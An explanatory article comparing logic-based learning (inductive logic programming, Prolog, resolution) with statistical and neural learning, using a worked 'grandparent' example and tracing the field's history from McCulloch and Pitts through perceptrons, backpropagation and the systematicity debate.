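# Logic-based learning and statistical or neural learning: why they grew apart and whether they can be combined

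## What logic-based and statistical learners each do

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with programs that improve at a task through examples or experience. Researchers have built such programs in two different ways. Some write knowledge as formulas in a formal logic, and their programs learn by finding new formulas, usually general rules, that account for the examples. Others give a program a large set of adjustable numbers and a measure of error, and the program learns by changing the numbers until its error on the examples is small. Neural networks, including those behind today's chatbots, learn in the second way.

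Logic-based and statistical learning have separate textbooks, standards of success and, to a large extent, researchers. Belle (2020), in *Symbolic Logic meets Machine Learning*, describes AI's development as loosely divided between a deduction camp and a learning camp, and considers the division unconstructive and perhaps ill-formed. Judging that view requires some vocabulary from each side. The small task of learning what "grandparent" means from facts about who is whose parent is enough to introduce most of it.

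### Formulas, meanings and proofs

A logical system has three parts, which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019), in *Learning Ex Nihilo*, write as a triple. A formal language settles which strings of symbols count as formulas. Rules of inference settle which steps from some formulas to others are allowed. A semantics settles what the formulas mean, and so when they are true. The best-known logical system is first-order logic, which has names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, connectives such as "and" and "if", and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). A first-order formula about families looks like this:

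∀x ∀y ∀z ( parent(x, y) ∧ parent(y, z) → grandparent(x, z) )

In English, for any people x, y and z, if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z.

Premises entail a conclusion (written ⊨) when the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true, whether or not anyone has proved it. A conclusion is derivable (written ⊢) when a chain of allowed steps leads to it from the premises. For example, the formula above and the facts that Alice is Bob's parent and Bob is Dave's parent together entail that Alice is Dave's grandparent, because no possible situation makes the premises true and that conclusion false. To derive the conclusion, one substitutes Alice, Bob and Dave for x, y and z in the formula, then infers it from the two facts. A system is sound if it derives only what the premises entail, and complete if it can derive everything they entail.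 Entailment and derivability are easy to confuse because they coincide in systems that are both sound and complete. First-order logic is complete, but second-order logic, which can also quantify over properties and relations, is not. Even in first-order logic, no algorithm can decide, for every set of premises and every formula, whether the premises entail the formula.

An automated reasoner is software that searches for derivations. Given premises and a question, it looks for a chain of allowed steps that answers the question. Because unrestricted first-order search is expensive, many reasoners accept only Horn clauses. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define these as clauses with at most one positive literal, which amounts to a rule with at most one conclusion. The grandparent formula qualifies. "Every parent is a mother or a father" does not, since it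 offers two alternative conclusions. The programming language Prolog runs on Horn clauses and a single inference step, resolution. In Prolog the grandparent rule becomes

`grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).`

where capital letters are variables, ":-" means "if" and the comma between conditions means "and". *On the Logical Content of Knowledge Bases* (2025) pairs this rule with four facts about a family. Eight more facts make a slightly larger one:

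```
parent(alice, bob).     parent(frank, bob).
parent(alice, carol).   parent(frank, carol).
parent(bob, dave).      parent(helen, dave).
parent(bob, grace).     parent(helen, grace).
parent(carol, eve).     parent(ivan, eve).
parent(dave, judy).     parent(eve, karl).
```

Prolog finds Alice's grandchildren by splitting the query into two smaller ones, first for a child of Alice and then for a child of that person. It tries Bob and finds Dave and Grace, then goes back, tries Carol and finds Eve. If the query is whether Alice is Helen's grandparent, Prolog finds no derivation and answers no. This answer depends on the closed-world assumption, which is that any statement that cannot be proved is false. Rule learners rely heavily on the same assumption.

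Grounding removes the variables from a rule by replacing them with every possible combination of named objects. The family has eleven members and the rule has three variables, so one rule becomes 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 rules about particular people, only ten of which have true conditions. With a hundred people, it would become a million rules. The advantage of grounding is decidability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, a program can always determine whether a variable-free statement follows from others, and in some classes of cases it can do so very quickly.

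The logic described so far is extensional, meaning that the value of a formula depends only on the values of its parts. "If Alice is Dave's parent, then Ivan is Karl's parent" is true in first-order logic just because its first half is false. But knowing that Alice is not Dave's parent doesn't tell us whether "Judy believes that Alice is Dave's parent" is true. A logic with operators such as "believes that" is intensional. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu want such operators because much human reasoning is about what other people know and want. Prolog has no such operators built in, and the grandparent task doesn't need them.

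Logicist AI aims to build intelligent systems that represent knowledge as logical formulas and act on what they infer from them. The central component of such a system is an automated reasoner. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sketch, a designer writes down the agent's first beliefs. The agent then turns what it senses into further formulas, infers what it should do, acts, and senses again. Somebody has to supply general rules like the one about grandparents, unless the machine can learn them.

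### Errors, weights and probabilities

A statistical learner starts from data and a range of candidate functions. In the commonest arrangement, supervised learning, the data are inputs paired with the right outputs, and the learner picks the function whose outputs come closest to the right ones. A loss function turns "closest" into a number. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, used the squared error,

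E = ½ Σ (y − d)²,

where y is an output the network gives, d is the output it should give, and the sum runs over all outputs and all examples.

The network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total x through an activation function. Hinton used 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. The units form layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights, which store everything the network learns.

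Gradient descent finds the weights. For each weight w, the learner computes the slope ∂E/∂w, which is how fast the error rises as the weight increases. It then moves the weight in the opposite direction: Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small step size. Suppose a unit has a single input of 1 and gives 0.6 where it should give 1. The slope is (0.6 − 1) × 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) × 1 = −0.096. With ε at 0.5, the weight goes up by 0.048, and the next output is slightly closer to 1. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the outputs back to the inputs, to compute the slopes for weights deep inside the network. It takes the same order of computation as running the network forwards, which is why the method scales.

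Probability theory gives another account of what a learner should prefer. Bayes' rule states how probable a hypothesis H is once the data D are in:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the data, and P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if H is true. Suppose a child hears three pairs of people described as grandparent and grandchild, all linked through the grandchild's mother. "Grandparent" could mean any parent's parent or only a mother's parent. Both definitions entail all three pairs, so entailment alone can't distinguish between them. But if the two hypotheses start out equally probable and half of all real grandparent pairs run through a mother, the broad hypothesis gives the data a likelihood of ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 and the narrow one a likelihood of 1. The narrow hypothesis then has probability 8/9, which would drop to zero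 if the child heard of a single pair linked through a father. Practical systems often use a score of the form Belle gives, the logarithm of the likelihood minus a penalty for the size of the hypothesis. The penalty keeps the learner from making a hypothesis more elaborate just to fit chance details in the data.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from occasional rewards and punishments rather than from a list of right answers. It acts in an environment, observes what happens, and adjusts its policy, the mapping from situations to actions, to raise the total reward it can expect. A chess program, for example, may get no signal until the game is over, and then has to work out which of its forty moves affected the result.

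### Learning "grandparent" from rules

Suppose that someone who knows the family lists its ten grandparent pairs, such as Alice and Dave, or Ivan and Karl. Eleven people make 110 ordered pairs of different people, and the closed-world assumption turns the other 100 into negative examples. Inductive logic programming (ILP), the main school of rule learning, poses the problem this way: given background knowledge B (here, the parent facts), find a hypothesis H such that B and H together entail every positive example and no negative one. Cropper and Dumančić call a hypothesis complete if it meets the first condition and consistent if it meets the second. Four candidates show how these conditions work:

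| Conditions for grandparent(X, Y) | Pairs entailed | Correct (of 10) | Wrong (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| parent(X, Y) | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| parent(X, Z) | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| parent(X, Z), parent(W, Y) | 52 | 10 | 42 |
| parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the only condition for grandparent(X, Y) is parent(X, Z), anyone who has a child counts as a grandparent of everybody. Adding parent(W, Y) requires Y to have a parent, but that parent need not be X's child. Replacing W with Z makes Y's parent and X's child the same person, which corrects the rule.

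Far less data can be enough. *SMT + ILP* (2020) illustrates the same rule with three parent facts and one grandparent pair. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) gives a harder version, in which the eight background facts mention only mothers and fathers. The system, ∂ILP, had to invent an auxiliary predicate, `pred1`, which in effect means "parent". It defined `pred1` by two rules, one for fathers and one for mothers, and then defined "grandparent" as `pred1` of `pred1`.

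The learned rule names nobody, so it can be applied unchanged to a family of any size. But it may not be true of every family, because a formula that begins "for all x, y and z" covers infinitely many cases, and agreement with 110 pairs doesn't guarantee that it holds for the rest. Belle makes this criticism of standard rule induction, in which the learner does exactly the same thing whether its rule will apply to eleven people or infinitely many. He thinks the learner needs an analysis of the examples that nobody has observed.

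### Learning "grandparent" with a network

Hinton's network learned family relations of this sort. It had 24 input units for the members of two family trees, one English and one Italian with the same shape, and 12 more for relations such as "aunt", though not "grandparent". To find Colin's aunts, Hinton switched on the units for "Colin" and "aunt" and read the answer from 24 output units, one per person. The trees yield 104 such questions. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them, in 1,500 sweeps through the data, and kept four for testing. It answered all four correctly in one run and three in another. The input did not state anyone's generation, but after training, one of the six units that encoded the first person represented generation. Another represented the branch of the family, and another mainly the difference between English and Italian.

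Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, gave the family data used for Hinton's network to FOIL, a program that builds Horn clauses one condition at a time. Over 20 random divisions of the data, FOIL answered 78 of 80 test questions correctly, while the network had answered 7 of 8. These error counts are too small to rank the methods. The more telling difference is that FOIL's clauses also apply to people outside the two family trees, for whom Hinton's network has no input units.

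Later designs removed that restriction. *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) stores each relation as a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, with one entry for every pair of objects. To compute "grandparent", the machine can match the entries for parent(x, z) and parent(z, y) for every triple of people, use a small network to approximate "and", and take the largest result over all z to represent "there is a z". The same network is applied to every triple, so the number of weights does not grow with the size of the family. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (2021) reports a 100% success rate for Neural Logic Machines on the grandparent task, with families of 20 and of 100 people. Each figure is an average over 250 random families for the best of ten training runs.

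A perfect score on random families leaves other families untested. For some small networks, *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) covers the remaining families by proof. The networks were trained on 1,024 example structures with 10 to 40 objects each, and the method then bounds the range of values a network can produce in each logically distinct case. For the simpler relation "has a father", the output of one network always lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for a person without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for a person with one, so its sign gives the answer. For "grandparent", nine of ten runs produced a network that provably computes the rule on every finite family in the declared domain, assuming exact arithmetic. The tenth check was inconclusive. The result shows that a network's weights can represent a rule exactly, but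 the checker needs the correct rule in advance, so the method can't certify a network when nobody knows the rule.

### Four differences

The learners differ first in how they represent what they learn. The logic-based learner produces a sentence that a person can read, dispute and add to the background knowledge for the next task, while the statistical learner produces a list of weights that assigns each pair a score. A score such as 0.7 can express doubt, whereas a plain rule gives only yes or no. But Hinton had to study the weights separately to find out what they encoded.

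Logic-based and statistical learners also have different standards of success. Under the strict ILP definition, a rule must entail every positive example and no negative ones. If a careless informant lists Alice as Judy's grandparent when she is her great-grandparent, the correct rule no longer entails every positive example and fails the test. For a network, the same mistake raises the loss a little. The ultimate goal in statistical learning is low expected error, meaning the average over new cases drawn from the same source. But a useless learner can also have a low average error, since answering "no" to all 110 pairs is right 91% of the time. Hara and Watanabe therefore weight the loss so that the rare positive pairs count as much as the common negative ones. In practice the two standards have moved closer together. Most ILP systems now only try to entail as many positive examples and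 as few negative ones as possible. Aleph, a widely used system, by default subtracts the number of negative examples entailed from the number of positive ones, which is effectively a measure of error.

Both kinds of learner need a lot supplied in advance. A rule learner needs suitable predicates, background facts, and limits on the form its rules may take. Without such limits, Belle points out, it could return the list of examples as its hypothesis, since the list entails all of them. A network needs an architecture, a way to encode its inputs, a loss function, and usually far more data. Cropper and Dumančić, who write as advocates of ILP, summarize the contrast as few examples versus many. That fits the cases here, where the rule learner had one family and the network had 1,024 structures, but the rule learner needed so few examples partly because a person chose "parent" as the relation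 to start from.

Finally, the two kinds of learner search differently. In the table above, changing one letter, W to Z, reduced the number of wrong pairs from 42 to 0. There is no rule between those two, so a rule learner can't improve by small adjustments. It has to move from one candidate to another and rule out whole groups of them by logical argument. If each of 20 possible conditions may be present, negated or absent, a single rule can have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of conditions. A learner with numerical weights can use gradient descent, because its error changes smoothly as the weights change.

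A learner can represent what it learns as logical rules and still use statistical methods to find them. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) starts from the strict entailment definition and uses gradient descent to search for rules that meet it. The system gives each possible condition three weights, for present, negated and absent, and converts them into probabilities. Training lowers a statistical loss until one option dominates, and the system then extracts an ordinary rule.

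### Three senses of "combined"

Whether the two traditions can be combined depends on what "combined" means. In the weakest sense, it means that one program contains components of both kinds, and engineers have long built such programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends treating logical, probabilistic and neural techniques as one toolbox, and cites IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as a system that used several of them. The most deliberate attempts at this kind of combination are neurosymbolic systems, in which a neural network passes its output to a procedure that reasons over explicit symbols.

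A combined theory would be a larger achievement than a combined program. It would have to explain, within one framework, when a hypothesis is correct, how much evidence supports it and how hard it is to find, with entailment and expected error as special cases. A working program doesn't provide such a theory, since its parts may only pass answers to each other. The same encyclopedia entry treats combined applications as virtually certain but calls deep theoretical integration "only a possibility for the future".

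The third sense is a single research community with shared training, shared problems and agreement about what counts as a result. Researchers disagree even about the word "learning". Cropper and Dumančić report that many researchers are surprised to hear that ILP is machine learning. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, by contrast, argue that most of what AI researchers call learning, including deep learning, is "nothing of the sort", because to learn something is to come to know it, which takes a true belief and a justification one can express.

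## 1943 to 1991: One field divides into two

The first mathematical theory of neural networks was expressed in formal logic. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, noted that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, so its firing can represent a proposition that is true or false at a given moment. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), they assumed that a neuron fires when a fixed number of its excitatory inputs are active together, and that a single active inhibitory input prevents it from firing.

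Under these assumptions, neurons work as logic gates. Suppose a neuron has two excitatory inputs, A and B, each worth 1 when active. Its threshold is the total it needs in order to fire:

| A | B | Total | Threshold 1 (OR) | Threshold 2 (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If B is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, the neuron computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts combined such gates to explain an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays there. Let N₁ and N₂ be the heat and cold receptors, and let each step through the network take one unit of time. A neuron for the feeling of heat should then fire at time t if N₁ fired at t − 1, or if N₂ fired at t − 3 and not at t − 2. This condition translates directly into a wiring diagram.

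McCulloch and Pitts proved that a network without loops can compute any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over its inputs at fixed earlier times, provided that the combination is false when every input is silent. This condition is needed because no neuron in such a network fires without input.

The wiring in these networks is fixed. McCulloch and Pitts knew that learning changes a nervous system permanently, and they showed that a fixed network with loops can imitate one whose connections change. But they denied that this formal equivalence explained learning. Their theory describes what a given network computes, but someone still has to find a network that computes the right thing.

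### Programs that reason

One response was to leave neurons aside and program a computer to reason with formulas. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon did this in 1956 with the Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs in propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". It took its theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. One of the first is that if p implies its own negation, then p is false: (p → ¬p) → ¬p. The program had the axiom (A ∨ A) → A. Substituting ¬p for A gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. Since "p → q" is defined as "¬p ∨ q", ¬p ∨ ¬p can be rewritten as p → ¬p, which completes the proof. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. It searched using rules of thumb and could miss proofs. Newell and Simon were more interested in how people solve problems than in logic itself.

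John McCarthy's programme was fully logicist. At a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, he proposed a program called the advice taker. In the best-known example, the program is given the facts that it is at a desk, that the desk is at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk to a car and drive within a county. Given the goal of being at the airport, it should deduce that it must walk to the car and drive. McCarthy thought that a program had to be able to accept a fact before it could discover one, so the advice taker was to learn first by being told. A progress report by McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who had earlier built and studied neural networks, describes the plan as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences.

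The advice taker needed a way to make deductions in first-order logic. Earlier theorem provers began by replacing variables with specific terms, and the number of terms can become enormous. Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965) gives an example with only two premises in which the first adequate set contains more than 10⁶⁰ terms. Resolution proves the same result in one step because it makes only the substitutions needed to match two formulas.

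Here is a resolution step with two premises from Robinson's paper, where Q(x) means that x is a natural number, a is zero, and f(x) is the number after x:

1. Q(a)
2. ¬Q(x) ∨ Q(f(x))

The second premise is "if x is a natural number, so is the next number", rewritten with "or". Q(a) and ¬Q(x) would contradict each other if x were a, so the procedure substitutes a for x throughout the second premise. Finding the least specific substitution that makes two expressions identical is called unification. The contradictory pair then cancels, leaving Q(f(a)), which means that one is a natural number. To prove a conclusion, the program adds its negation to the premises and resolves until it reaches the empty clause, which is a contradiction. In this example the negation is ¬Q(f(a)), which immediately cancels with Q(f(a)).

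Robinson proved that this single rule is complete, meaning that if a set of clauses is contradictory, repeated resolution eventually yields the empty clause. This can take a long time, because an undirected program also derives facts it doesn't need. From the same two premises, it will derive that two, three and four are natural numbers, and never stop. Robinson ended his paper with principles for pruning the search, and search has been the main practical difficulty ever since. Still, by 1969 the advice taker had a working mechanism. Green (1969), in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, stored facts in first-order logic and used a resolution prover, extended so that a proof that something exists also supplies an example of it.

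### The perceptron

In *The Perceptron* (1958), Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, complained of the many brain models that were merely "logical contrivances" for particular algorithms, and listed McCulloch, Pitts and Minsky among the model-builders. Such models required exact wiring, while a brain's connections seemed largely random at birth. Boolean algebra is poorly suited to a system whose detailed structure nobody knows, so Rosenblatt used probability theory. He called his position "connectionist" because it located memory in the connections rather than in stored images.

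In a perceptron, a retina of sensory points feeds a layer of association units through random connections. Each association unit fires if its excitatory inputs outweigh the inhibitory ones by at least a threshold, and the association units feed the response units that give the answer. Only the strength of the association units' influence changes with experience. Rosenblatt compared several ways of changing it. The rule that became standard corrects the weights only after a mistake. Let x be the list of signals that reach a response unit, w the list of weights, and y the right answer, +1 for "fire" and −1 for "don't". If the sign of the weighted sum w · x disagrees with y, or the sum is zero, then

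w ← w + y x.

According to *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024), lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, training ends when the program gets through all the examples without a correction. For the AND gate, adding a third input that is always 1 lets the rule learn the threshold as well. Starting from zero weights and going through the four cases in the order of the table above, the rule makes 18 corrections. It learns weights of 3 and 2 and a threshold of 4, which correctly implement AND.

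A theorem guarantees that the rule finds weights that classify every example correctly whenever such weights exist. Novikoff worked on the problem in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, and *Theory of Neural Networks* gives the result with a bound on the number of corrections. Suppose some weights w*, scaled to length 1, classify every example correctly with a margin of at least γ, meaning that y w* · x ≥ γ. Let R be the length of the longest input. Then the rule makes at most R²/γ² corrections. The proof bounds the length of w from below and above. Each correction raises w · w* by at least γ, so after k corrections the length of w is at least kγ. But the rule corrects only when w · x has the wrong sign or is zero, so each correction adds at most R² to the squared length, and after k corrections the length is at most R√k. Both bounds can hold only if k ≤ R²/γ². For AND, R² is 3 and the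 best γ² is 1/17, so the rule makes at most 51 corrections.

The theorem assumes that suitable weights exist. For exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is active, they do not. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ would have to satisfy four conditions:

- It stays silent when both inputs are off, so 0 < θ.
- It fires for the first input alone, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- It fires for the second input alone, so w₂ ≥ θ.
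- It stays silent when both are on, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is larger than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find values that satisfy all four.

Three units are enough to compute XOR, however. One fires for "A and not B", another fires for "B and not A", and an OR unit combines their outputs. McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 theorem already covered this case, because XOR is false when both inputs are off. But in the 1960s nobody had a good rule for training the units in the middle.

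### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) asked which patterns a perceptron can recognize at all. They defined a perceptron more broadly than as a single unit on raw inputs. It applies a set of yes-or-no tests, called partial predicates, to a picture and answers yes when the weighted sum of the results exceeds a threshold. If any test were allowed, a perceptron could recognize any pattern, because a single test could compute the whole answer. The theorems therefore concern perceptrons in which each test is limited either to a small region of the picture (diameter-limited perceptrons) or to a fixed number of points anywhere in it (a number called the perceptron's order).

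Some patterns, such as convexity, are easier to recognize than they look. Tests on three points at a time are enough for a picture of any size, because a figure fails to be convex only if there are three points on a line with the outer two inside the figure and the middle one outside.

A diameter-limited perceptron cannot, however, recognize connectedness, the property of being all in one piece. Minsky and Papert showed this with four long figures that differ only at their ends. The first is disconnected. Changing either end connects it, but changing both leaves it disconnected. No test in the perceptron covers both ends, so each change adds the same amount to the weighted sum whether or not the other is made. To accept the two connected figures, the perceptron needs each change alone to raise the sum above the threshold. Making both changes then raises the sum even further, and the perceptron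 wrongly accepts the fourth figure as connected. The argument is the same as the one for XOR, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

The book extends the result to perceptrons of limited order. On a grid of 100 by 100 points (with opposite edges joined), some tests would have to look at many hundreds of points. The parity theorem is stricter. A perceptron that decides whether the number of active points among n is odd must have at least one test that looks at all n, according to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a set of university course notes. XOR is the case of n = 2.

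These theorems concern what weights can represent, regardless of how the machine finds them. Minsky and Papert also attacked the use of the convergence theorem as evidence of learning. A real machine has finitely many settings and could find the right one by trying them all, so its learning should be judged by how much faster it is than exhaustive search. For some geometric patterns, learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. Minsky and Papert thought that significant learning needs significant prior structure, but they did not oppose learning machines.

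None of this applies to networks with several trainable layers. In a closing passage, Minsky and Papert gave their intuitive judgment that the extension to such networks would prove "sterile", and they invited others to confirm or reject it.

### Why researchers left neural networks

By about 1970, most funding and talent in AI had gone to symbolic programs. Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the participants, disputes the usual explanation that the book had proved networks hopeless. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a 1996 article, Olazaran argues that the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own authority and control over resources, produced the "official" reading of the debate, that neural networks had to be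 abandoned. Among specialists, the evidence remained open to several interpretations.

Olazaran holds that the winning side's technical superiority is a result of a controversy's closure and so cannot be its cause. This rules out in advance the possibility that the better argument simply won. But the mathematics supports his main point, because theorems about networks with one layer of trainable weights could not force anyone to give up on networks with several.

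Money also made a difference. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, spent far more on symbolic AI than the Office of Naval Research spent on Rosenblatt, according to that office's Marvin Denicoff, whom Olazaran quotes, as reported in KubeDojo's unsigned online history, *The Perceptron's Fall*. Symbolic researchers were also exceptionally well placed. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* counts Minsky, Simon, Newell and McCarthy among the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and credits them with founding the three leading AI laboratories. AI as a whole grew steadily through the 1970s, so a general loss of interest cannot explain the decline of neural networks.

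In *One AI or Many?*, an essay reproduced on the Daily Papert website, Seymour Papert retells the history of the rivalry as an ironic fairy tale about two sisters, a science of the brain and a science of computers, who compete for ARPA's money. He admits that some hostility lay behind the research for *Perceptrons*, because he and Minsky thought money and effort were going to waste.

They had some grounds for thinking so. In the book they estimated that as many as a hundred groups had already experimented with perceptrons and similar machines, with generally disappointing results. The machines did well on simple problems but deteriorated quickly on harder ones, and making them larger seldom helped. It seems most likely that poor results had already made leaving the field attractive, the book gave researchers a respectable reason to leave, and the distribution of funding made it easy. No source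 quantifies how much each cause contributed. Some researchers, including Teuvo Kohonen, Stephen Grossberg and Kunihiko Fukushima, kept working on networks throughout the 1970s.

### Backpropagation reopens the contest

The missing training rule became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published "Learning representations by back-propagating errors". Paul Werbos had described the essential method in a 1974 doctoral thesis, with little effect. The main obstacle had been the threshold unit, whose output jumps from 0 to 1. A small change in a weight usually leaves that output unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. A smooth activation function provides one. Training then determines what the units between input and output compute. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed networks learning XOR and parity, and concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism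 about multilayer learning had been misplaced.

Gradient descent in a layered network lacks the perceptron rule's guarantee of finding suitable weights whenever they exist. It can stop where every small change increases the error, even if much better weights exist elsewhere. Minsky and Papert had not changed their minds when they reissued their book in 1988. In 1969 they had warned against experiments that ignore what happens when a small model grows to a useful size, and learning XOR with a handful of units did not show what would happen at that size. But they had lost the narrower argument about whether a layered network could learn what a single layer cannot represent.

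### The systematicity argument

Networks were now a rival theory of the mind as well as a technique. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked that theory in "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture". They started from systematicity: anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They argued that a theory of the mind should explain why these abilities come together.

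According to the symbolic theory, a thought has parts, as a sentence does. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same three parts, put together by the same rule, so a mind that can form one thought has everything it needs to form the other. In the simplest kind of network, each thought might have its own unit, and one could build a network that has the first unit without the second. Giving John, Mary and loving a unit each doesn't help, because both thoughts would switch on the same three units. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore argued that a network without structured representations cannot explain systematicity, the link between these two abilities, while a network with them is merely one way of implementing a symbolic system, as a silicon chip is another, and adds nothing new to psychology.

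Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Colorado, replied that representations could have structure without being symbolic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. His method, tensor-product binding, which he set out in full in 1990, represents each thing (a "filler") by a list of numbers and each position it can occupy (a "role") by another. It binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second, which gives a grid. It represents a whole sentence by adding the grids.

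Take John = (1, 2), Mary = (2, −1), lover = (1, 1) and beloved = (1, −1). The verb would have a role of its own, which the example leaves out. "John loves Mary" is John bound to lover plus Mary bound to beloved:

```
John x lover      Mary x beloved     John loves Mary
 1   1              2  -2              3  -1
 2   2       +     -1   1        =     1   3
```

"Mary loves John" uses the same four lists but gives a different grid:

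```
Mary x lover      John x beloved     Mary loves John
 2   2              1  -1              3   1
-1  -1       +      2  -2        =     1  -3
```

Multiplying each row of the first grid by the lover list, entry by entry, then adding the products and dividing by 2 (the squared length of that list) recovers the lover. The rows give (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the lover is (1, 2), or John. The same calculation with the beloved list gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (1 − 3)/2 = −1, which is Mary. In the second grid, Mary is the lover and John is the beloved. Adding John and Mary without roles would have given (3, 1) for both sentences.

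All of these operations are multiplications and additions that a network can carry out, so the example refutes the claim that patterns of activity can't represent who does what to whom. Recovery is exact only if no role is a mixture of the others. The grids also become large when phrases are nested. With 100 numbers for a filler and 10 for a role, a phrase nested three levels deep needs 100 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 numbers.

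Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the representation has no real parts. No number in the grid for "John loves Mary" belongs to John alone, so John's list isn't there to cause anything. In their view, a network can be systematic if somebody chooses the right vectors, but nothing in the theory requires it to be. The first half of this reply is weak, because David Chalmers showed in the same year that structure that exists only implicitly in the numbers can guide what a network does. He trained a network to turn encoded active sentences into encoded passive ones without first extracting their parts, and it succeeded on sentences outside the training set.

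The second half is better, but it also applies to symbolic systems. A grammar can allow "John" as a subject but not as an object, and a symbolic system with that grammar would understand one sentence without the other. Symbolic theorists avoid this by assuming a grammar that treats all names alike, just as Smolensky assumed that any filler could go with any role. Neither architecture explains systematicity without such an assumption. Smolensky's construction also does not show whether a network would learn anything like it through training alone, which researchers have tested extensively since 2018.

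### Doubts among the logicists

Drew McDermott of Yale University, himself a logicist, made the strongest criticism of logicist AI in these years. He had spent years on formal theories of time, action and planning. Logicists doing such work planned to write down in logic what ordinary people know about the world, and to work out later how programs would use it. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), McDermott argued that this plan makes sense only if much of thought is deduction, or close to it, because otherwise axioms don't settle what a thinker should conclude from them. He had found less and less deduction as he pursued the project.

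A driver whose car won't start concludes that the battery is flat. This is a sensible explanation, but the facts don't entail it, since the fuel tank may be empty. Planners also choose a course of action without proving that it will work. Logicists had tried to accommodate such reasoning with non-monotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Steve Hanks and McDermott tested these logics on a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. The intended rule was that things stay as they are unless something changes them. But the logics equally allowed two outcomes: the gun stays loaded and the victim dies, or the gun becomes unloaded without explanation during the wait and the victim lives.

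McDermott concluded that AI researchers would have to write programs whose inferences no logic justified. Others have since repaired the shooting example in several ways, and a logicist can answer that logic is still useful for stating facts, whatever method is used to draw conclusions from them. But this answer concedes a lot, because if deduction is only a small part of thought, a theory of intelligence must also explain the rest. McDermott did not suggest that neural networks could provide that explanation.

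McCarthy, who remained a logicist, thought the networks of the 1980s had a more basic fault, which he called their "propositional fixation" in a 1988 commentary on Smolensky's work. Their inputs represent facts about one fixed situation, and they learn combinations of those facts, with no variables that range over objects. For example, building the grandparent rule from McCulloch and Pitts's gates takes one AND gate for each grounding, so adding a twelfth family member requires 397 more gates, whereas the rule in first-order logic stays the same. Hinton's family-tree network had the same limitation. McCarthy also wanted to be able to extend a system by telling it a new fact, as with the advice taker, and there was no obvious way to do this with a trained network.

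Tensor products partly answer McCarthy's objection, because the same role can take any filler. They can represent that John loves Mary, but that alone doesn't provide a way to state or learn that something holds of everybody. His objection was largely correct about the networks of the time, but Neural Logic Machines later showed that it didn't hold for networks in general.

Minsky, who had by now worked on both sides, thought it was a mistake to treat the two approaches as rivals. In "Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy" (1991), he argued that purely numerical networks are inherently poor at reasoning, while purely logical systems are inherently poor at representing the loose associations that help a reasoner decide which facts to consider. Other parts of a system also cannot examine or reuse the knowledge stored in a network's weights. Minsky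 wanted researchers to build machines from many different connectionist and symbolic components, with further components to manage them and choose the right one for each problem. He doubted that researchers would find a single unified theory of intelligence.

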